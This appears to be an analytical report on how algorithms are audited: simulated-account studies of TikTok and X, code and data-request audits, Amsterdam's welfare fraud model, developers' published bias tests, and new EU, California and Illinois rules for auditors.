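These figures do not establish that TikTok targets minors with creator videos because they are advertisements. The accounts liked only videos about their own topic, so TikTok presumably filled their feeds with that topic. If nine in ten videos in the beauty account's feed were about beauty, about nine in ten of the unlabelled advertisements would be too, even if TikTok treated them like any other video. Comparing the advertisements with the other videos in the same feed would help to settle this. The gap in the law exists either way, because minors receive advertising that suits their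 interests.

Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled formal advertisements, but they have little evidence for this. Of the 28 formal advertisements shown to minors, 21 went to one account and seven to the gaming account. Three of the gaming account's seven were about games, compared with two of the other account's 21. The team reports this difference as statistically significant but discounts it because the numbers are so small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the data neither establish profiling nor rule it out.

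The audit had one account of each kind and no identical control accounts. Gaps of more than 80 points are too large and consistent to be just drift. The tailoring also looks stronger for minors than for adults in all three pairs, but that could easily be chance.

### Simulated users that behave like nobody

The main weakness of simulated accounts is that they may not behave like any real person. No real teenager likes and bookmarks every fitness video and instantly skips everything else. Such single-minded accounts probably make personalisation look stronger than it is for most people, and they could also miss effects that depend on a mixture of interests.

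Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used a language model instead of a script to operate their test accounts. They created 14 personas from US census data and a survey-based classification of political views. GPT-4o read each post on X in the role of a persona and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers ran 80 accounts per persona, 1,120 in total, from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

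For each persona, 20 accounts gave X the persona's own details. Three other groups of 20 gave a different age, sex or location, while the instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same. The team assigned accounts to groups at random, so a systematic difference between groups would have to come from X's response to the changed detail.

The accounts divided their time between the For You feed, which X's algorithm selects, and the Following feed, which lists posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the Following feed and were 39 percent more common in For You, which implies a share of about 5.4 percent. They were 80 percent more common in For You for left-leaning personas, with no clear change for right-leaning personas. Right-leaning posts were 23 percent more common in For You, and the share of left-leaning posts did not change significantly. Some of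 these differences may arise because For You includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow.

Changing a user's age, sex or location had little effect on average. Two of the 18 average effects were significant on their own, but neither remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. When the team examined each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also found effects on all six types of content. X therefore probably responds to these details, but in different directions for different users. About half of the 26 effects are likely to be false positives, and the study can't identify which ones.

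Morosini and colleagues do not know how well GPT-4o imitates people on social media. The prompt pushed it to react to at least one post in five, and all the accounts were new. The researchers argue that any constant bias cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This argument is reasonable for the results on age, sex and location, but it does not apply to the comparison of the two feeds. If GPT-4o likes more angry posts than a real person would, X will show it an angrier feed.

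Evidence from real users makes the political result more credible. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a study that Twitter conducted before it became X, which found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Auditors can also ask volunteers to share their viewing records, then check whether the simulated accounts watch and like similar things.

### Reading X's published code

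X published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer audited the updated version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, setting aside code the current product never calls. They used Anthropic's Claude models to search the files and checked the findings themselves.

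They sorted the components into four classes: those whose logic and settings are both public, those whose logic is public but whose values X sets elsewhere, those where the code only calls a service that X has kept private, and those that appear only as a name. They also found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release.

| Missing part | What an auditor can see | What an auditor cannot find out |
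|---|---|---|
| Main ranking model | It receives the author's verification status | Whether paying for a checkmark raises a post's rank |
| Values of 30 ranking weights | All are zero in the public code | Which reactions X rewards, such as likes or replies |
| Instructions and definitions for Grok, X's language model | Grok can label posts as spam or low quality | Why a post gets a label, and how often Grok is wrong |
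| On/off settings | Grok's labels are off by default | Whether X has turned them on |
| Criteria for "evergreen" posts | Such posts have extra routes into the system | Who selects them, and how |

In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying accounts' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. These explicit boosts no longer run. Payment may still increase a post's reach through the ranking model, but the public code doesn't show whether it does.

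The release also contained code left over from 2023, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist. An auditor who didn't check which code was in use could have reported mechanisms that X had abandoned. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In January 2026 X released a separate, rewritten version, which this audit does not cover.

Bekavac and Mayer treat the missing parts as a list of things to request from X. For example, a researcher who obtained the ranking model could score the same post with and without a verified author.

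### Uber drivers' requests for their own data

People in Britain have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this right to study Uber. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests this data for gig workers, and analysed records from 258 drivers covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers helped choose the questions. The records came from Uber's own systems and often included the passenger's fare, which Uber had stopped showing drivers.

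Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023, and the passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately. Uber had previously kept a fixed 25 percent of each fare. After the change, its average cut was still 25 percent, but the median was 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It also tended to keep a larger share of higher fares, which an average of percentages can hide. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34 percent.

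Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures include the time drivers spend waiting for a job, which has increased. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour in the second year.

The study cannot establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The number of drivers and the demand for rides also changed, and there was no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old terms. The sample is small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to join. Following the same drivers over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers also depended on what Uber chose to record, and usable fares were missing for the year before dynamic pricing.

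### What each method can establish

| Method | Cause | Scale | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Can identify a mechanism, but often not its strength | Does not show how many people it affects | None involved |
| Direct scrape | Usually weak | Can cover a great deal of public content | Does not show who saw what |
| Simulated accounts | Strong for traits assigned at random | Limited by cost and by platforms blocking accounts | Behaviour is artificial |
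| Carrier puppets | Strong when two versions run side by side | Limited by cost and by possible harm to bystanders | Real people are affected |
| Volunteers, including data requests | Weak without a comparison group | Often hundreds of people | Real behaviour, but volunteers may be unusual |

Combining methods can make up for some of these weaknesses. In the TikTok case, simulated accounts showed that minors can receive advertising that closely matches their interests. Data from volunteers could show how much of this advertising real teenagers see, and TikTok's internal records could show whether its system takes into account that a video is an advertisement.

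The distinction between simulated accounts and carrier puppets is also less clear than it appears in the table. A simulated account that likes a video adds to the video's like count and may slightly change what other people see. Solarova and colleagues kept the number of accounts small partly for this reason.

### Terms of service and the right to data

Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and relied on *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US case brought by researchers including Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms*. The court held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a computer crime. A platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

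Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act allowed them to breach TikTok's terms because they were studying a systemic risk. That reading is plausible but uncertain, since the provision gives researchers access to publicly available data and does not mention simulated accounts.

Official access to platform data has become harder to get. X ended free research access to its API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that researchers need such data to check whether new protections for teenagers work, including those in Meta's recent US settlement.

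The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to commission yearly audits, and Article 40 separately gives outside researchers a right to data. Researchers apply to the platform for public data. For non-public data, under Article 40(4), a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers". They must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. That country is usually Ireland, whose regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

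The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one of the first applications. The team asked for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the process. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the applicants qualified as vetted researchers.

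National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. None had succeeded by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Bruns also reports that X rejects about three quarters of researchers' requests, while TikTok approves about three quarters.

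In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. In July 2026 it approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge.

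According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the services under the Act's strictest rules in August 2026. Those rules include the duty to give researchers data.

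## How organisations audit their own systems

A platform's own staff can see its data without a regulator's permission. They can test a system before the public uses it, look up the training records behind a disparity, retrain the system and test it again. But they work for the organisation whose product they are testing, which usually decides whether to share the results with anyone else.

### The SMACTR method

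In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out an internal audit that a dedicated group of employees runs before a system launches. The audit has five stages, which are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). Artifacts are the documents that record how engineers built the system and what the auditors found.

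| Stage | Who takes part | Documents | What can hold up the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors and an ethics review board; the product team supplies its plans | Ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment | A use that conflicts with the company's stated principles |
| Mapping | Auditors, who interview engineers and product staff | Map of the people involved, interview notes, first list of possible failures | Nothing yet, but the list decides what to test |
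| Artifact collection | Engineers and product staff, with auditors checking | Datasheets describing the data, model cards describing the model, a checklist | Missing documents, because the review cannot begin without them |
| Testing | Auditors | Test results, chart of risks | Failures that are both likely and serious |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers, then management | Repair plan, design history, audit report | Problems the team cannot fix |

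The list of possible failures, called a failure modes and effects analysis, is a standard tool in aerospace. Raji and colleagues apply it to a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The booth might not work for people with autism, or for people from cultures where nobody smiles for a formal photograph. The auditors would test these cases first, and could then recommend retraining on more varied faces or leaving the automatic trigger off by default. The paper's other example is a tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the company might stall or cancel the project after the audit. Both clients are invented, so the paper doesn't show how often a real company would cancel.

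The method does not automatically block a launch. The auditors' findings inform the decision, but management makes it. Raji and colleagues ask how close two groups' results must be for a system to be acceptable, and leave the answer to future standards. A company can commit to a limit in advance, as pymetrics said it did with the four-fifths rule.

### Practice since 2020

Organisations have adopted documentation more widely than other parts of internal auditing. Developers of large models now often publish a model card, or a longer system card, with each release. Some newer methods examine the whole process around a system. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) describes a trial of one such method in the recruitment workflows of two organisations. Staff thought some of the hazards it identified were unlikely or already under control, but participants at both organisations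 said the exercise had drawn their attention to neglected problems, especially with generative AI, and had made them consider other tools.

Many organisations do much less. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a survey of practitioners, 87 percent agreed that diverse datasets make AI fairer, but only 41 percent said their organisations ran bias audits to check how inclusive their datasets were. Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) were concerned about a lack of systematic fairness testing. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) warns that people who volunteer for such studies tend to care about fairness and may exaggerate what they do about it, so the true picture may be worse. Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud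 model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either.

A keen employee working alone can't easily make up for weak organisational incentives to audit. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, found that audits and other work requiring a team were the practices most strongly associated with organisational incentives. Actions that one person could take depended less on the employer.

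### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did far more than most organisations to audit its own model, Smart Check. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 because it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. The city wanted to show that it could do better. It disclosed Smart Check's code to Lighthouse, which investigated the model with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes their story.

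City staff began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's first review of each welfare application. It calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The model added up contributions from individual features, so staff could see what had raised a score.

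The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its labels for these cases were open to interpretation. The cases were also unrepresentative, because more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

**The first bias test.** The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. As its criterion, the city chose the false positive share. Unlike the false positive rate, it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group. Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model:

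| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city compared the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, and by that criterion non-Dutch applicants fared about 30 percent worse than Dutch ones. Among people who did not warrant investigation, they fared 70 percent worse. The two measures differ because the figures imply that 60 percent of non-Dutch applications in these data had something wrong with them, compared with 47 percent of Dutch ones. If the city had brought the wrongly flagged share to 13.7 percent in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one.

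The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

**Reweighting.** The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. The usual formula is:

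weight = number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated / actual number of cases

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 past cases, 400 concerning people with a non-Western nationality and 600 concerning people with a Western one. The label "investigation worthy" was given to 260 of the first group and 240 of the second. Half of all cases have the label, so if it were unrelated to nationality, 200 and 300 would have it. Each labelled non-Western case therefore gets a weight of 200/260, or 0.77, and each labelled Western case gets 300/240, or 1.25. The unlabelled cases get 1.43 and 0.83 respectively. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions. Reweighting would help to correct the data if past investigators had been too hard on non-Western applicants, but it would remove a true pattern if the groups really differed.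 The records alone can't show which was the case.

In a retest after retraining, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Lighthouse later found that the original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that reweighting had widened this gap.

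The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, did not approve it and wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that checking everyone was disproportionate when about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal results by nationality could still conceal discrimination against groups such as migrant women.

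In a live pilot in 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The differences between groups had also changed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

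Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The change between groups is harder to explain. Overcorrection might account for the result by nationality, but the retest had shown no sign of it, and the city had not reweighted by sex. The applicants may have been different, or the investigators may have judged them differently. The change could also be due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a 22 percent difference would give a z of only 1.4.

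Comparing the model with caseworkers on the same applications would have helped. Lighthouse says the model replaced caseworkers entirely during the pilot, so there was nothing to compare it with, but the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time.

Staff wanted about another year to work on the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own test had found them biased too.

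### What AI developers publish about their own tests

Developers of general-purpose models don't know which decisions customers will use the models for, so they mostly rely on standard test sets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card.

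BBQ covers traits such as age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the correct answer is the 22-year-old. The bias score is positive if a model's errors tend to follow stereotypes and negative if they tend to go against them.

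| Model | Correct, ambiguous questions | Correct, clear questions | Bias score, ambiguous | Bias score, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | −0.91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02% | −2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55% | 1.77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | −1.84% |

The ambiguous questions are now too easy to tell these models apart. A model could also get all of them right by answering "unknown" every time, which is why the clear questions matter. Mythos 5.1 still gets a tenth of those wrong, and is slightly more likely to answer "unknown" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype. The scores are averages over all the traits, so they could hide a problem with one group. BBQ has also been public since 2021 and may have leaked into training data. Above all, answering a quiz question differs greatly from making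 a decision about a person. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in an older Claude model's hiring decisions only after adding realistic details about the employer.

The card covers political bias at similar length. Anthropic sends the model 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides of an issue, and another Claude model grades whether both received equally serious answers. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. A grader from the same family is convenient, but it may share the blind spots of the model it grades. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

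Anthropic introduced this method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies at the time faced new procurement rules from the Trump administration and complaints of political bias that could become serious business risks.

Developers' interest in bias against social groups seems to have fallen. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 release reports from developers on seven topics, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, before recovering to 1.09 in the third. One employee of a commercial developer told the researchers that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay."

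Across all seven topics, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies of each topic but gave a release report zero on every topic it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gave, not how good the tests were.

### Arguments for and against relying on insiders

Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. An interviewee in the study by Reuel and colleagues said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers have limited ability to anticipate the risks their systems pose to the outside world. Giving internal auditors more independence would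 improve their incentives but would not necessarily help them foresee more risks. Amsterdam's team, for example, seems to have wanted a fair model but didn't check how it treated parents.

Outsiders also rarely see the results of internal audits, as Verma and colleagues point out. *Auditing of AI* (2024) cites the criticism that, without agreed standards, a company's claim to have audited its system is hard to verify. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's algorithm register named the city's own bias analysis as an advantage of the pilot, but residents could not tell from the entry how narrow that analysis was.

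The main argument for internal audits is that they can find problems before a system is used. Amsterdam found the disparity by nationality before the model had affected any applications, and its staff could retrain the model and check the result. Outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when people have already been harmed, and can seldom repeat a test on each new version. Even Lighthouse, which had the code, had to ask the city to run its tests, because data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. When the city ran them, it could not reproduce all of its own earlier results, which is a good reason to keep the kind of design history that Raji and colleagues recommend.

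## Who performs external audits and how independent they are

An outside auditor has less reason than an employee to protect a product, but many outside auditors depend on the organization they audit for fees, data or permission to publish. For example, Deloitte was working for Amsterdam when it approved the city's fraud model. Anyone judging an auditor's independence needs to know who chose the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, who set the criteria and who can delay the results.

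### Kinds of external auditor

Companies often hire a professional firm to audit their algorithms. The accountancy firms EY and KPMG audit large online platforms this way, and employers covered by New York City's hiring law also choose their own auditors. A hired firm can question staff and read internal records, but its client can choose a different firm for the next audit.

Public laboratories do not depend on keeping clients. In NIST's taxpayer-funded face recognition tests, developers submit working software without its source code, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. The main weakness is that developers decide whether to take part and which version to submit, which may not be the one they sell. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has tested face recognition for police forces. Other public bodies can demand records by law, as GAO can from the IRS.

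University researchers usually choose their own subjects and criteria. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only ordinary customer access to audit the three face analysis services. Researchers who want internal data have to negotiate for it, and may have to show the company their findings before publication, as the researchers who audited pymetrics did.

Journalists and campaign groups are also free to choose their targets. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using scores obtained from a Florida county through a public records request. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), credits this work with prompting a re-evaluation of the program. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium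 or high risk score. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both findings can be true if the groups' rearrest rates differ, because false positive rates are mathematically tied to base rates. ProPublica was independent of the vendor, but its conclusion still depended partly on the measure it chose.

In a newer arrangement, outside evaluators work inside an AI company. The best known is METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI models.

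| Auditor and example | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who sets the criteria | Who can delay or block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired firm: EY at Meta | Meta | Meta | Documents, interviews, inspection of some systems | EU law, as the firm interprets it | Meta can remove confidential parts |
| Public laboratory: NIST's face recognition tests | NIST runs the tests; developers choose to enter | Taxpayers | Working software, without source code | NIST | NIST |
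| University researchers: *Gender Shades* | The researchers | Universities and research funders | The same as any customer | The researchers | Nobody, unless they signed a data agreement |
| Journalists and campaign groups: ProPublica on COMPAS, Worker Info Exchange on Uber | They choose themselves | Mostly donors and grants | Public records, or data that users request | They do | Nobody in advance, though a company can sue |
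| Evaluators inside a company: METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Mostly METR's donors | Similar to an employee's | METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's own claims about risk | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |

Auditors with the most freedom to publish tend to have the least access to the system they are auditing. Journalists, for example, can publish a damaging finding but may never learn its cause. A hired firm could trace the cause but might have to keep it confidential.

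### The yearly audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the Act bans fees that depend on the audit's result and excludes firms that sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous 12 months. A firm may audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row. The platform still selects the firm and supplies most of the evidence.

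In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024, to see how the auditors had checked three rules about algorithms. Solarova also led the test of TikTok's advertising to minors.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
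| No profiled advertising to minors | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of a European Commission investigation |
| No advertising targeted with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Checked that the system blocks forbidden keywords |

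Most of these checks establish that a control exists but give little evidence of what the algorithm does. Suppose a platform's system inferred from viewing habits which users were probably ill and showed them advertisements for dubious cures. No advertiser would have selected an illness or typed a forbidden keyword, so none of the checks in the last row would detect the problem. Similarly, Meta shows no advertising to users it identifies as minors, but a 14-year-old who claims to be 19 would still see advertisements meant for adults.

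The firms worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial statements. It lets auditors inspect documents, watch procedures, interview staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves. These methods suit a rule such as "two managers must approve every payment", which stays the same until somebody changes it. But a recommendation system keeps retraining on new data, so findings from March may be out of date by June. KPMG gave this as a reason it lacked evidence about TikTok.

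Platforms' own statements can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it showed to test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although the accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations could draw false conclusions about how the system works.

TikTok received negative audit conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not verify something, while YouTube received a positive one based on a claim without figures. If regulators take these results at face value, a platform benefits from having an auditor who expresses fewer doubts.

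Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors who depend on platforms for income become lenient. They do not show that fees changed any conclusion, and KPMG's criticism of a paying client is some evidence against a simple version of the theory. The firms may also have tested more thoroughly than the public reports show, because those reports leave out confidential annexes. EU rules require only "sufficient" and "reliable" evidence, so the firms had to decide how much testing was enough. The researchers' preferred remedy, testing with simulated accounts, is their own specialism, but it would address the right problem, because a firm could run such accounts throughout the year without relying on the platform's description of its system.

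### California's rules for auditors

California has regulated auditors before requiring companies in general to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The first law, SB 813, creates a status for specialist auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must decide how to select them and when to suspend them. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) allows them to charge a market rate to the company they assess if the fee does not depend on the result. It also states that no company has to hire one.

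Earlier drafts of the law gave developers a large incentive to seek certification. In one, certification was a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by a model; in a later one, it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a lawsuit. This is probably an improvement, because legal protection from a certificate would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

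The second law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The definition in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A newspaper that tests a chatbot's answers on its own initiative is probably outside this definition, since it is not assessing internal controls, but a court might have to decide where the boundary lies.

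Registered auditors must not:

- have a financial or other interest that would impair their independence, apart from a reasonable fee
- audit a system or process that they helped to design or run
- assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the audited matter as an employee of the company in the past 12 months
- let people working on the audit seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.

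An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final version, an auditor could ask the company for a job within days of signing the report, unless the agency adds a stricter rule. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead of this list.

Each auditor on the public register will have to describe its procedures, name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about their accuracy. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. But auditors do not have to pass an exam or show a minimum level of experience to register.

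The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and EY, opposed both laws. In mid-August, it said the laws "put the cart before the horse" because AI standards were still developing. In a letter about SB 813 later that month, BSA (2026) added that the state could designate organisations with no record of successful audits and no independent check of their methods. BSA also expected companies to buy audits they did not need, in case a court later asked why they had none.

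The complaint about qualifications is strong. A state designation will impress customers and judges, who cannot easily assess an auditor's methods, and the final law lets the agency decide how much expertise is enough. The argument that the law came too early is weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that standards for their conduct were missing. The committee's staff inferred that this lack of a framework had been the main obstacle to earlier audit requirements, several of which legislators had removed from bills. If legislators wait for the profession to mature before writing any rules for it, they could wait a long time, especially if nobody has to buy its services. BSA would prefer impact assessments and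 risk management programmes, but these are less independent because companies can carry them out themselves.

### Illinois's yearly audits of AI developers

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The requirement applies to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

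The developer hires and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins (2026) note that the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gets access to the materials reasonably necessary for the work. It must name everyone involved and disclose conflicts of interest.

The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the Act and how good its internal controls are. One of the developer's main duties is to publish and follow a safety framework. The Act lists topics the framework must cover, but the developer sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had fully complied with a framework that was too weak.

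Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. It must also send the redacted copy to the state. A developer that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Since $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of the smallest covered developer's annual revenue, the publicity may matter more than the fine.

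The Act concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. The definition would not cover a model unfairly rejecting thousands of job applicants.

Other governments are considering similar rules. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to propose licences for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In Congress, a discussion draft published in June 2026 would make large developers hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year.

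Illinois could have made auditors less dependent on their clients without spending public money. The state already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the Act, and it could charge them for audits in the same way, then choose the auditors itself. Anthropic's suggestions for federal law, which the California committee reproduces, include a similar idea: government or pooled funding, so that evaluators need not rely on any one developer.

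### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI developers have given outside evaluators access, though no law yet requires it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

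OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

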